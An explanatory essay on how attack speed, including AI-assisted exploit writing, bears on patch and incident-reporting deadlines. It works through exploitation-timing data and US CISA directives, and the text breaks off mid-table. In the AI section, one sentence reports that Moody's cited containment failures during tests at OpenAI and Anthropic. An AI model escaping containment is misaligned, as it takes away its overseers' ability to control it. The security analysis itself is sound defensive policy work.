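# Attack speed and the deadlines in cyber incident reporting and patching rules

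## How reporting and patch deadlines work, and how they can assume a slow attacker

Governments, financial supervisors and private certification schemes set deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its configuration that an attacker can use, and for reporting break-ins. A patch deadline limits the time between a stated event and the fixing of a vulnerability. A reporting deadline limits the time between a stated event and a report to an authority, customers or the public. Some deadlines are as short as an hour, and others are a month or longer.

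Many reporting and patch deadlines date from years when skilled people needed days or weeks to turn a published flaw into a working attack. AI now does much of that work in hours. That does not make every deadline obsolete, because a rule has to be quicker than the attacker only if it is meant to stop a break-in. Some rules are meant to help a regulator learn from a break-in, and some try to do both.

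### One vulnerability, from discovery to report

In a hypothetical case, a software company sells a file-transfer server, and an insurer runs three copies of it to exchange documents with hospitals. A security researcher discovers that a malformed upload lets an outsider run commands on the server. The researcher tells the company privately and gives it 90 days to release a fix before the details become public. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and the period is usually 90 days. In *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out that the practice assumes discovery is scarce, so nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. They cite one estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. An attacker who found the flaw during those 90 days would have a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers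 exploit before a patch for it exists.

On the eightieth day, called day 0 here, the company releases a patch with an advisory and a CVE number, the standard identifier for a public vulnerability. The patch only protects systems where it has been installed. For this reason, *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, a model from the long-standing US disclosure coordination centre CERT/CC, separates "fix ready" from "fix deployed". The release also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

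The insurer's rule gives it 14 days from release. It tests the patch and installs it on two servers on day 13, but overlooks the third, an old machine left over from a migration. Meanwhile, somebody has written an exploit, working code or steps that use the vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. The first known attack, on an unrelated firm, comes on day 16, so the time-to-exploit is 16 days. For a zero-day, this number is negative. On day 18, the US cyber agency CISA adds the vulnerability to its KEV catalog, a list of vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. An exploit appears on a public website on day 19. CERT/CC treats public exploits and observed attacks as separate events that can happen in either order, since attackers have reason to keep their own code hidden.

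An intruder enters the forgotten server on day 21 and copies claims files in small batches until day 26, when an analyst notices the traffic. Those five days are the dwell time. The insurer disconnects the server that afternoon. This is containment, which means limiting harm without a patch. On day 27 a manager classifies the incident as major. The insurer reports it to its supervisor on day 28, a week after the break-in but still on time, because its rule allows 24 hours from classification.

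Real cases seldom have dates this clear. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected open records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They could date disclosure for 98% of them but found patch evidence for only 15.7%, and none of the records included the date the vendor learned of the flaw. For 2,401 of the vulnerabilities, the earliest date of exploitation was the day a catalog listed it. Someone has to notice an attack before a catalog can list the vulnerability as exploited, so a deadline that starts at listing starts late, usually by an unknown amount. On some days catalogs added whole backlogs of vulnerabilities whose exploitation had often begun years earlier.

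### The five parts of a deadline

Each deadline in the insurer's story has a start event, a duration, a required action, a recipient and a purpose. For a patch deadline, the recipient is whoever checks the work.

| Rule | Start event | Duration | Required action | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Release of the patch | 14 days | Install it | Auditor | Keep attackers from using the flaw |
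| First report | Classification as major | 24 hours | Outline the incident | Financial supervisor | Limit the damage and warn other firms |
| Final report | End of the incident | 30 days | Explain the cause and the repairs | Financial supervisor | Learn from the incident |

The length of a deadline is the easiest part to compare across rules, but it can mislead unless the reader also knows what starts the clock. The Financial Stability Board's *Recommendations to Achieve Greater Convergence in Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023) gives the most detailed account of the options, based on a survey of the financial authorities that this international body coordinates. A few of those authorities start the clock when the incident occurs. A firm may then miss the deadline before it knows about the incident, although that risk gives it a reason to invest in detection. Starting the clock at detection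 is fairer to the firm, but the first report may contain very little. Other authorities start the clock when the harm passes a threshold of seriousness, often called materiality. This suits incidents that build up slowly, but it depends on the firm's judgement, and the authority hears nothing until then. Some authorities therefore also ask for reports of incidents that are likely to cross the threshold.

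In the invented case, a 24-hour limit would have run out on day 22 if it started at occurrence, day 27 if at detection, and day 28 if at classification. The choice of start event alone moves the deadline by up to six days.

The wording of a deadline can also affect when firms report. The Financial Stability Board found that deadlines for a first report range from "immediately" to 72 hours, and that most fall within 24 hours. It warns that firms may put off a report due "immediately" while they study the incident, and that reports may bunch up just before a fixed deadline. If they do, a 72-hour limit is better read as a delay of nearly 72 hours than as a maximum that few firms reach.

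### What a report is for, and how long it can wait

CISA's *Sharing Cyber Event Information* says quick reports let the agency help the victim, warn others and spot trends. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen gave much the same reasons for mandatory reports in an announcement carried by NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*. Supervisors and investors have other uses for the information, and how soon a report is needed varies a good deal among these purposes.

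Help is most useful to a victim while the intruder is still active, so the tolerable delay in reporting is some fraction of the attack's duration. In the Financial Stability Board survey, only 13% of authorities took an active part in the technical resolution of incidents, so a faster report to a financial supervisor will not usually bring technical help. 87% of authorities used reports to manage the effects of an incident, for instance by deciding whether to make a public statement to maintain confidence in the financial system. The tolerable delay for that work depends on how fast the damage spreads.

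A warning helps other firms only if it reaches them before the attacker does. If a crew breaks into one insurer a week by hand, a report three days after the first break-in still leaves time to protect nearly all the rest. If the crew's software can attack every exposed server overnight, the same report reaches firms that the crew has already robbed. About 96% of the surveyed authorities used reports to understand or coordinate sector-wide incidents, and attacker speed strongly affects how well reports serve that purpose.

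Supervision is much less urgent. An authority can wait weeks after an incident to judge whether an insurer manages its systems competently, or whether the authority's own regulations have gaps. It often judges better then because the facts are clearer. Collecting data on trends can wait even longer.

Investors need to learn of a loss before they trade at a price that doesn't reflect it. The cost of delay to them depends on the size of the loss and the number of trading days before the company discloses it. How long the intruder took hardly matters, because a four-minute theft and a four-week theft can do the same damage to a company's value.

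One report can have several of these purposes and achieve only some of them. The insurer's report on day 28 was early enough for the supervisor's assessment but two days too late to help stop the theft. Its value as a warning to other firms depended on how many of them still had an unpatched server.

### The test, and four ways to fail it

We can test each rule by asking whether it would still serve its purpose if a step in the attack took minutes instead of days. If it would not, the rule contains a human-paced assumption, which is a feature that serves its purpose only if attackers need human working time for a step.

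The test gives different results for two of the insurer's rules. The patching rule allowed 14 days, and the insurer protected two servers on day 13, three days before the first known attack. If an attacker had built the exploit within an hour of the patch's release, both servers would have been vulnerable for almost two weeks even though the insurer obeyed the rule, so this rule fails. The rule requiring a final report within 30 days of the incident's end passes despite its longer deadline, because an explanation of how the old server went unnoticed is as useful after a five-minute theft as after a five-day one.

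Because the question is conditional, a rule that fails it may not have failed in practice yet. Lbath and colleagues report that demonstrations have produced exploits from public fixes within hours, but that the time from disclosure to recorded attack has not noticeably shortened so far.

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, asks a similar question about the EU's law on product security. The paper identifies four unstated premises in the law, including that finding flaws takes scarce human effort and that exploitation is rare enough to notice. It says a rule "bends" if AI makes it harder to satisfy and "breaks" if AI makes compliance meaningless. The distinction is useful, but the premises are reconstructed from the legal text and are not evidence of what the drafters believed. Mayoral-Vilches's own company, Alias Robotics, works on the remedy the paper proposes, which is continuous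 defence by AI agents.

The 14-day patch rule fails because it allows more time for patching than the attack takes. A shorter deadline would fix this if the insurer could meet it.

A deadline that starts at patch release, even one of an hour, gives no protection against a zero-day, which attackers exploit before the patch comes out. This gap existed before AI. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study of 138 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023 and later found under attack, of which 97 were zero-days. In their own data, the evidence of a patch was dated after the evidence of exploitation for 59 vulnerabilities, by a median of 7.6 days, although both dates may lag the real events. Faster attackers widen the gap, because the supply of zero-days used to depend on slow searching by experts. A rule can close it only by requiring the firm to contain the flaw while it waits for a patch.

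Other rules depend on people sorting and classifying incidents first. The insurer's manager took a day to call the incident major, which was tolerable because the theft lasted five days. If a theft lasted 40 minutes, even a meeting called at once would probably begin after the files had gone. The Financial Stability Board reasons that the limit can be shorter where the clock starts at a materiality threshold, because the firm has already partly assessed the incident. This is sensible, but the limit doesn't cover the assessment itself, so a two-hour deadline may follow two days of unregulated deliberation.

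Weekends and holidays can also make a deadline too long. Three working days that start at 5 p.m. on a Friday end at 5 p.m. on the following Wednesday, 120 hours later, and a public holiday on the Monday makes it 144. Periodic scans add delay before the deadline starts. If a firm scans for vulnerabilities once every 30 days and its patch deadline starts when the scan finds one, a new flaw waits 15 days on average, and up to 30, before the deadline starts to run. A monthly scan is merely slow if the attacker also needs weeks, but if the attacker needs an hour, nearly every new flaw is open to attack before the firm has looked for it.

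### Durations that reflect what defenders can manage

A long deadline does not prove that the drafters believed attackers were slow. They may have based it on how fast a hospital or a town council can test and install a patch.

The classic statement of the defender's problem is by Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*. An administrator who patches too early may install a faulty patch that cripples the system, and one who patches too late may suffer a break-in. Their rule is to patch at the first time *t* when

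f(t) × R + A ≤ b(t) × B

On the left side, f(t) is the probability that the patch is faulty and nobody has noticed yet, R is the cost of recovering from a faulty patch, and A is the cost of applying the patch. On the right side, b(t) is the probability of a break-in if the administrator does not patch, and B is the cost of that break-in. The left side falls as other users try the patch and find its faults, while the right side rises as attackers acquire tools.

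To estimate the risk from faulty patches, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18%. Half of the faulty patches were discovered within 17.5 days. Discoveries slowed at about 10 and 30 days after release, so the researchers suggested those as good times to patch. Their advice was for administrators without the staff to test and install every patch at once. They noted that it would work much less well if everyone followed it, because someone has to install the faulty patches first for the faults to be found.

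They had no usable data for b(t), the attacker's side of the formula, so they based their figures of 10 and 30 days only on the record of faulty patches. A 30-day deadline could have been set the same way, without any estimate of attacker speed.

It could still fail the test, because the formula includes b(t) whether or not anyone measured it. Suppose applying a patch costs $1,000, recovering from a bad patch costs $10,000 and a break-in costs $100,000. With an 18% chance of a fault on the first day, patching that day has an expected cost of $2,800, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 2.8%. If attackers need two weeks to write an exploit, that chance stays near zero for a while and waiting is rational, but if they need only an hour, it may pass 2.8% on the first afternoon.

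Still, defenders can't always patch and report quickly. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a patch for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. Reporting also takes work. In a case study that the Financial Stability Board prepared with a large international bank, a single serious incident would require the bank, within 72 hours, to telephone at least five authorities, write 7 to 13 reports and complete 12 to 14 initial forms. Much of that work falls on the small team that is also trying to remove the intruder.

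The reason for a deadline's length therefore matters less for deciding whether a rule fails than for deciding what to do about it. If drafters allowed 14 days because they thought attackers needed 20, they can shorten the deadline. If they allowed 14 because the insurer's staff need 13, cutting it to three days will mostly lead to late patches, unless the insurer also gets automatic updates, more staff or permission to disconnect the server first and test the patch afterwards.

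## How fast attackers and defenders now move

The dates in the insurer's story were invented, and we depend mostly on security companies for real ones. These companies count what their own customers and sensors detect. They also start timing from different events, so two accurate figures can look contradictory.

The most quoted measure of attacker speed is the average time-to-exploit published by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. The average was 63 days in 2018, minus one in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports averages of 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and five days for 2023. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's latest annual report, Kutscher (2026) takes the negative average to mean that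 attackers now routinely exploit vulnerabilities before a patch exists.

### Why the average fell below zero

A few extreme cases can make the mean time from patch to first exploitation negative. Suppose attackers first exploit nine vulnerabilities five days after the patch, and a tenth 115 days before it, because a spy agency had been using that one for months. The mean is minus seven days, but a firm that always patched within four days would have done so before the first known attack in nine of the ten cases.

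Very late attacks distort the mean in the other direction. For 2023, Mandiant's analysts left out 15 of their 138 vulnerabilities because attackers took abnormally long to exploit them, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, a translated blog post about the study. Including those 15 would have raised the average from five days to 47. That would have been higher than the 32-day average for the previous two years, but the two figures are comparable only if Mandiant kept the outliers in the earlier one.

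The start of the series has the same weakness. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) examined 60 vulnerabilities from January 2018 to September 2019 for Mandiant. Attackers had exploited 58% of them before a patch was available, so the median time-to-exploit was already below zero at about the time the mean was 63 days. A few very late attacks kept the mean that high. One of the flaws had a CVE number from 2010 and was first seen exploited in 2019. A nine-year wait adds about 55 days to the mean of a sample of 60, so the result depends heavily on whether the analysts counted such cases. The 2023 study covered only vulnerabilities disclosed that year, so it could not include a nine-year wait.

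Better detection may also account for some of the fall. CPO Magazine's article *Mandiant* points out that companies have become better at noticing zero-days, so the high count for 2023 may partly reflect attacks that would have gone unseen in earlier years. The count has since stayed below its 2023 level. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

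Still, attackers seem to have become faster at exploiting flaws that already have a patch, which the industry calls n-days. Only two of the 41 n-days in the 2023 study went more than six months before the first known attack. In earlier years, at least a quarter of exploited vulnerabilities went that long, according to CPO Magazine.

### What a deadline of D days leaves exposed

To judge a patch deadline we need the whole spread of times. Let F(t) be the share of exploited vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited somewhere by t days after the patch. Under a deadline of D days, a firm that always patches on the last permitted day will still be unpatched at the first known attack for a share F(D) of them. That share has two parts:

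F(D) = F(0) + [F(D) − F(0)]

F(0) is the share of vulnerabilities that are zero-days, and no patch deadline can prevent their first exploitation. The part in brackets covers vulnerabilities first exploited between the patch's release and the deadline. When a regulator shortens the deadline D, only this part shrinks.

Mandiant's 2023 data give real values for F. The 97 zero-days among the 138 vulnerabilities make F(0) 70%. Among the 41 n-days, attackers exploited 12% within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, which works out at 5, 12 and 23 vulnerabilities. Adding these to the 97 gives:

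- F(1) = 102/138 = 74%
- F(7) = 109/138 = 79%
- F(30) = 120/138 = 87%

On these figures, cutting a deadline from 30 days to one lowers the exposed share of vulnerabilities only from 87% to 74%. Excluding zero-days, it lowers the share from 56% to 12%. Regulators need the first calculation to decide whether a patch deadline is enough by itself, and the second to decide whether to shorten it.

F also overstates the danger to any single firm, because it counts the first exploitation anywhere in the world. In July 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its document-sharing server. Help Net Security, citing Mandiant's investigations, reports that at least two groups had already used the flaw as a zero-day and three more began after the patch. The vulnerability counts towards F(0), yet a firm that patched at once was protected against the three later groups, and against the first two as well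 if they had not reached it yet. A short deadline therefore has some value even for zero-days, because it limits how many firms attackers reach after the patch, which F does not measure.

### Other data sets, other answers

Mandiant's samples are small and include only vulnerabilities whose date of first exploitation analysts could establish. Several larger collections measure time from the publication of the CVE entry, which is often on the same day as the patch. Metrick and colleagues found that vendors released the patch on the day of disclosure in 59% of their cases, though the average gap between the two was about nine days.

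VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploits, keeps its own catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, which is much larger than CISA's. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) covers the 884 vulnerabilities for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. For 29% of them, that evidence appeared on or before the day the CVE was published. The company cautions that not all the same-day cases were zero-days. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) repeats the count for 495 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026.

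Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, did a similar count for 1,732 entries in CISA's KEV catalog and found a median of 242 days between publication and confirmed exploitation. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 vulnerabilities from late 2024 to mid-2026, using attack reports from servers that run the company's free security software.

| Data | Clock starts at | Vulnerabilities | Exploited by day 0 | By day 7 | By day 30 |
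|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2018–19 | Patch | 60 | 58% | about 70% | about 85% |
| Mandiant, 2023 | Patch | 138 | 70% | 79% | 87% |
| CrowdSec, 2024–26 | CVE publication | 332 | 36% (day 1) | 63% | 85% |
| VulnCheck, 2025 | CVE publication | 884 | 29% | – | 38% (day 31) |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | CVE publication | 495 | 23% | – | 39% (day 31) |
| CISA's KEV catalog | CVE publication | 1,732 | 13% | 25% | 32% |

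A 30-day deadline leaves 32% to 87% of exploited vulnerabilities exposed, depending on the data set. Most of this spread comes from differences in which vulnerabilities each data set includes. VulnCheck counts a vulnerability in the year when evidence of exploitation first appears, however old the flaw is, and 111 of its 884 entries for 2025 were more than four years old. Mandiant's 2023 sample could not include flaws that old. CrowdSec detects attacks using rules that it writes as new flaws appear, so its sample probably leans towards recent vulnerabilities that attackers try against everybody. Its sensors also record attempts whether or not they succeed.

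CISA's catalog also looks slow because of the listing lag described earlier. Heaton appears to treat a flaw as confirmed on the day CISA listed it. VulnCheck found that it usually had evidence earlier than CISA, sometimes by years.

The collections of recent vulnerabilities are the better guide for a rule about newly released patches. They agree reasonably well, and they fit with a newer finding by the security company Rapid7 that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The collections with slower exploitation show that an old flaw can become dangerous years later, perhaps on a forgotten server.

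Between the two Mandiant rows, the published mean fell from 63 days to five, but the share exploited within a month of the patch barely changed, from about 85% to 87%. A 30-day patch deadline was already too slow for most exploited vulnerabilities in 2018.

### After the break-in

Patch deadlines address only intrusions that exploit software vulnerabilities. Exploits were the entry point in 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 and could trace. Others began with a stolen password or a phone call that deceived a help desk, and faster patching would not have prevented those. Reporting deadlines apply to all of these intrusions, so the relevant speeds for reporting are how fast an intruder moves once inside and how quickly the victim notices.

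Criminals often divide the work of an attack. One group infects many computers through fake browser updates or malicious advertisements, and another uses the access for something more profitable, such as ransomware. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 22 seconds between the first group's break-in and the hand-off of access to the second, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

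The 22 seconds reflects a change in how the groups work together. The first group used to sell its access on underground forums, and finding a buyer took time. Now it often installs the second group's software during the original infection, so the hand-off is complete almost immediately. The second group can then start work whenever it likes. In one 2025 case that Help Net Security describes, the second group began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after the infection, and eventually destroyed backups and deployed ransomware. Investigators saw a hand-off of any kind in only 9% of their 2025 cases, up from 4% in 2022.

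Defenders used to have a working day after an alert about a minor infection to clean the machine before anyone dangerous arrived. Leaving such alerts until the next morning is now risky, because the intruder may already have found a buyer for access to the machine.

Global median dwell time, by contrast, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans who get hired as remote IT staff under false identities, two categories that each had a median of 122 days. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden access tool that spies install on network equipment, intruders stayed for an average of 393 days, far longer than the 90 days that many firms keep their logs. A larger share of patient intruders raises the median even if ransomware crews are as quick as ever, so the increase doesn't show that attackers in general have slowed down. Over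 a longer period the median has fallen, from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026*.

Where a reporting deadline runs from detection, the clock in a typical Mandiant case starts two weeks after the break-in. The median dwell time was about nine days when the victim's own staff found the intruder and 25 days when an outsider told them. The difference between a 24-hour and a 72-hour limit is small by comparison, so a regulator who wants to hear sooner after a break-in would gain more from faster detection than from a shorter deadline. However, these figures come from organisations whose incidents Mandiant investigated, and a small firm that never hires investigators may take longer to notice a break-in or never find out.

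### How fast defenders patch

Verizon, the US telecoms company, found in its 2026 annual study of data breaches that organisations had fully remediated 26% of the KEV catalog vulnerabilities in their systems, with a median time of 43 days. In October 2026 the credit-rating agency Moody's reported a median of 87 days for patching vulnerabilities with known exploitation, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

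The two medians almost certainly cover different groups of vulnerabilities. If organisations had fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities, 43 days cannot be the median for all of them, because more than half were still open. The 43-day median presumably covers only the vulnerabilities that were fixed, which would mean that organisations had fixed about 13% of the total by day 43. The Moody's median includes unfixed vulnerabilities, so half of the exploited flaws were still open 87 days after disclosure.

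Even so, the studies differ on how much ever gets fixed. Moody's found that half of the vulnerabilities were closed within three months, while Verizon found that barely a quarter were closed at all. The word "fully" may explain some of this gap. The insurer in the invented case patched two servers out of three, so on a strict count it had not remediated the vulnerability. The source of the data probably matters too. Moody's used data from Bitsight, which rates security largely by scanning systems visible from the internet, and firms tend to patch those systems first.

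The Moody's figures also rely on data that predates their publication. The data is from February 2026 and covers vulnerabilities disclosed over the previous two years. Moody's warns that attack and patching times may both have changed since.

The median time to patch was 107 days for vulnerabilities with no known exploitation and 87 days for those known to be exploited. The 20-day difference, about a fifth of the longer time, is modest given how much official guidance tells firms to patch exploited flaws first.

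Slow patching does less harm than one might infer from these medians, because attackers ignore most vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 exploited vulnerabilities to its catalog for every 100 CVEs published. A firm that patched the right 2% within a day and the rest more slowly would be fairly safe, but it is hard to know which 2% to patch first. Public exploit code is a poor guide. According to Help Net Security, 72% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023 with a published exploit or demonstration had no known exploitation.

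### How much of the change is due to AI

Mandiant's average fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 58 of those days had gone by 2023, before AI could do much of this work. Attackers could also be very fast without AI. Metrick and colleagues recorded two vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within hours of the patch in 2018, and nine more where the first likely attacks came within two days of someone publishing exploit code. Part of the later acceleration has an organisational cause. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) describes Chinese espionage groups that have become adept at passing new exploits to one another. Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

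AI should speed up attacks most where exploits are hard to write. Two vulnerabilities from 2023 had nearly identical severity scores, close to the maximum. One, in a payments add-on for WordPress websites, was simple to exploit, and attacks began the day after an exploit became public. The other was in Fortinet's network equipment, where attackers had to get past several layers of memory protection and a custom scrambling scheme. Exploits were public almost at once, but nearly three months passed before the first known attack. Mandiant's analysts attributed the delay to the time and skill needed to make the exploit reliable, so a model that can do that work overnight would remove the delay.

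Evidence that models can do this has grown quickly and now goes beyond the demonstrations in Lbath and colleagues' survey. deSouza wrote that by April 2026 Google's analysts had seen attackers using language models to develop exploits, and sellers advertising tools for this on underground forums. Google later identified the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI, according to its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this. Moody's judged in October that AI agents could already exploit vulnerabilities and compromise systems within days. It cited containment failures during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, but noted that nobody had publicly documented a campaign by real attackers on the scale of the OpenAI incident.

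Anthropic's Mythos models are the best-known example of AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. When the company announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, it warned that such discovery could help attackers hijack systems and steal data. VulnCheck says Anthropic claimed 23,019 findings in May. VulnCheck could trace 126 of them to published CVEs, and only one of those to a real attack.

VulnCheck concludes that the effect of AI on exploitation so far has been "real but modest" and that the warnings were overblown. It checked its catalog for 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had credited to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities in that period. Attackers exploited around 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with the company's comparison figures for 2024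 and 2025, although the number of published CVEs had risen by 45% in six months. VulnCheck's business depends on demand for exploit data, so if anything its scepticism runs against its commercial interest.

The 1.3% figure, however, comes from records that credit researchers who used AI to find a flaw and then reported it. An attacker who uses AI to write an exploit for a flaw someone else found isn't credited there, so the comparison would look the same whether criminals used AI for every exploit or for none.

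The steady count of early attacks is better evidence, because a general speed-up should raise it whatever tools attackers use. But the data end in June 2026, and exploitation is often discovered long after it starts. VulnCheck also found one sign of acceleration, a drop in the median time from publication to known exploitation from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. The share exploited in the first month hardly changed, at 38% and 39%, while the share of vulnerabilities more than a year old fell from 36% to 30%. That fall could reflect faster attackers, or the growing number of WordPress add-ons in the catalog, since specialist firms now search systematically for attacks on them. The change makes no difference yet for patch deadlines of 30 days or less.

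deSouza, who is chief operating officer of Google Cloud, disagrees with VulnCheck about how serious the threat is but is less far from it on speed. On deSouza's account, the window between disclosure and exploitation had already largely vanished before the newest models arrived, and the main worry now is the number of exploits that organisations will face at once. The article goes on to recommend a long list of Google's security products. The concern about volume has independent support, however. Microsoft broke its own record for security updates in three consecutive monthly releases during 2026. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, a pace about 40% above that of 2025. Many were worthless, including fake exploits written by AI, but someone had to read them to find that out.

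AI may be widening the gap between attackers and defenders by adding to defenders' work, before it has measurably shortened attack times. If staff need 87 days to fix half of the exploited flaws at the old volume, they will not get faster at a much larger volume unless they automate the work too.

Restricted access to the best models has probably held attackers back, but Moody's considers that barrier temporary. It cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, that freely downloadable models are four to seven months behind the leading ones in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months previously.

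The 2023 data suggest that AI still has room to speed up attacks. Of the 41 vulnerabilities that attackers first exploited after the patch, 18 took longer than a month to be exploited, so a firm on a 30-day deadline patched all of those in time. Some of the delay came from attackers who saw little value in the target, and AI won't change that. But if AI had brought all 41 attacks forward to within a week of the patch, F(30) would have risen from 87% to 100%, and a 30-day deadline would have been too late for all of them. A seven-day deadline, which was in time for 29 of the 41, could also have been too late for all of them.

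## US federal patch deadlines: from 15 days to three

In 2015 US civilian agencies had 30 days to fix a critical vulnerability on a system facing the internet. From 7 December 2026 they have three days to fix the most dangerous ones. CISA sets these deadlines in binding operational directives (BODs), which civilian agencies must follow. The directives do not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. Private companies don't have to follow them, though CISA encourages everyone to do so.

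CISA has changed the basis of the deadline as well as its length. BOD 19-02 (2019) based deadlines on a vulnerability's severity, and BOD 22-01 (2021) on whether attackers had already used it. BOD 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, bases them on evidence of attack and three other factors, and is the first of these directives to cite AI as a reason to patch quickly.

### Fifteen days for critical vulnerabilities

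The 30-day limit came from a directive that, as Federal News Network reported, followed a data breach at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Government scanners checked agencies' internet-facing systems from outside, and the 30 days started when each agency's weekly report went out. CISA's *BOD 19-02* cut this limit to 15 calendar days for critical vulnerabilities and added a 30-day limit for "high" vulnerabilities, the next grade down on CVSS, the industry's standard severity score.

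Both of the new limits ran from when a scan first detected the flaw. Under the old rule, a flaw detected just after one weekly report could wait nearly seven days for the next, so an agency might have had as many as 37 days from detection. The new rule cut that to 15 days.

When CISA (2019) announced the directive, it warned that the average time between discovery and exploitation was falling because attackers had become more skilled and persistent. It gave no figure for that time and did not derive the 15 days from it. It also reported that agencies had greatly reduced the number of critical vulnerabilities that stayed open for more than 30 days. CISA may have just halved the 30-day limit that agencies had learned to meet.

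The scans covered only fixed public IPv4 addresses (the older type of internet address) and could not detect flaws inside an agency's network. If a scan found no active device at an address, CISA rescanned it only every 90 days, so a server that came back online there could stay exposed for weeks before the 15 days began. An agency that missed the deadline had three working days to return a remediation plan explaining the delay, and CISA could take the matter to the agency's senior officials.

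BOD 19-02 fails the test for a human-paced assumption. Its 15-day patching deadline was the same whether or not anyone was attacking the flaw, and it protected a server only if attackers took longer to exploit the flaw than the wait for a scan plus the 15 days.

### Two weeks for vulnerabilities under attack

Severity was a poor guide to danger, because attackers never use most critical vulnerabilities and often combine several less severe ones. CISA's *BOD 22-01* therefore created the KEV catalog and required agencies to fix every vulnerability listed there, on both internal and internet-facing systems. A vulnerability qualifies if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as a patch. Agencies had two weeks to fix vulnerabilities with CVE numbers from 2021 or later and six months for older ones. CISA could shorten either deadline when the risk was grave.

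In practice, the deadlines were usually around two or three weeks and occasionally three days or one day, according to runZero, a company that finds and maps its customers' exposed systems. Tod Beardsley, who co-wrote runZero's account, ran the responsible section at CISA before joining the company. By 10 June 2026, 31 entries had carried a three-day deadline, and CISA had never explained how it chose them.

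The directive's web page suggests that CISA knew attackers often move faster than the two-week deadline. In a list of frequently asked questions, CISA states that attackers have used fewer than 4% of all CVEs. Of those, they used 42% on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days. CISA has updated the list since 2021, so these figures do not prove what the drafters knew. However, the same answer puts the national vulnerability database at just over 160,000 entries, and the database has grown quickly, so CISA probably wrote the answer within about a year of the directive.

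The rule's design is stronger evidence that the deadlines weren't based on attacker speed. A vulnerability enters the catalog only after somebody has exploited it, so nobody can have expected a deadline that starts at listing to beat the first attack. The rule also allowed six months for older vulnerabilities, which attackers had already had longer to work on. A limit based on attacker speed would have been shorter for those. CISA gave no reason for either number, but it most likely based them on what agencies could manage, including a backlog of old flaws.

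The two-week deadline was meant to protect agencies that attackers had not yet reached, so it still depended on attackers needing more than two weeks to reach them. Attackers whose software can try every exposed server overnight would reach most agencies on the first day.

BOD 22-01 had one safeguard that did not depend on a patch. An agency that could not apply the remedy in time had to take the system off its network or isolate it, and CISA granted no waivers. This duty began only when the two weeks ran out, by which time a fast attacker would have finished. Agencies also had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

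### Four questions set the new deadline

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) makes the deadline depend on four variables. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines them:

- **Exposure:** whether outsiders can reach the system over a public network such as the internet.
- **KEV status:** whether the vulnerability is in the KEV catalog.
- **Exploit automation:** whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to breaking in.
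- **Technical impact:** "total" if the exploit gives complete control of the software or reveals everything on the system, and otherwise "partial".

Exposure is a fact about the agency's system, and the other answers are facts about the vulnerability. The same flaw can therefore have one deadline on a public web server and another on a machine in a locked laboratory. The four yes-or-no answers allow 16 combinations:

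| Vulnerability and system | Not automatable, partial impact | Not automatable, total impact | Automatable, partial impact | Automatable, total impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days + triage | 3 days | 3 days + triage |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + triage |
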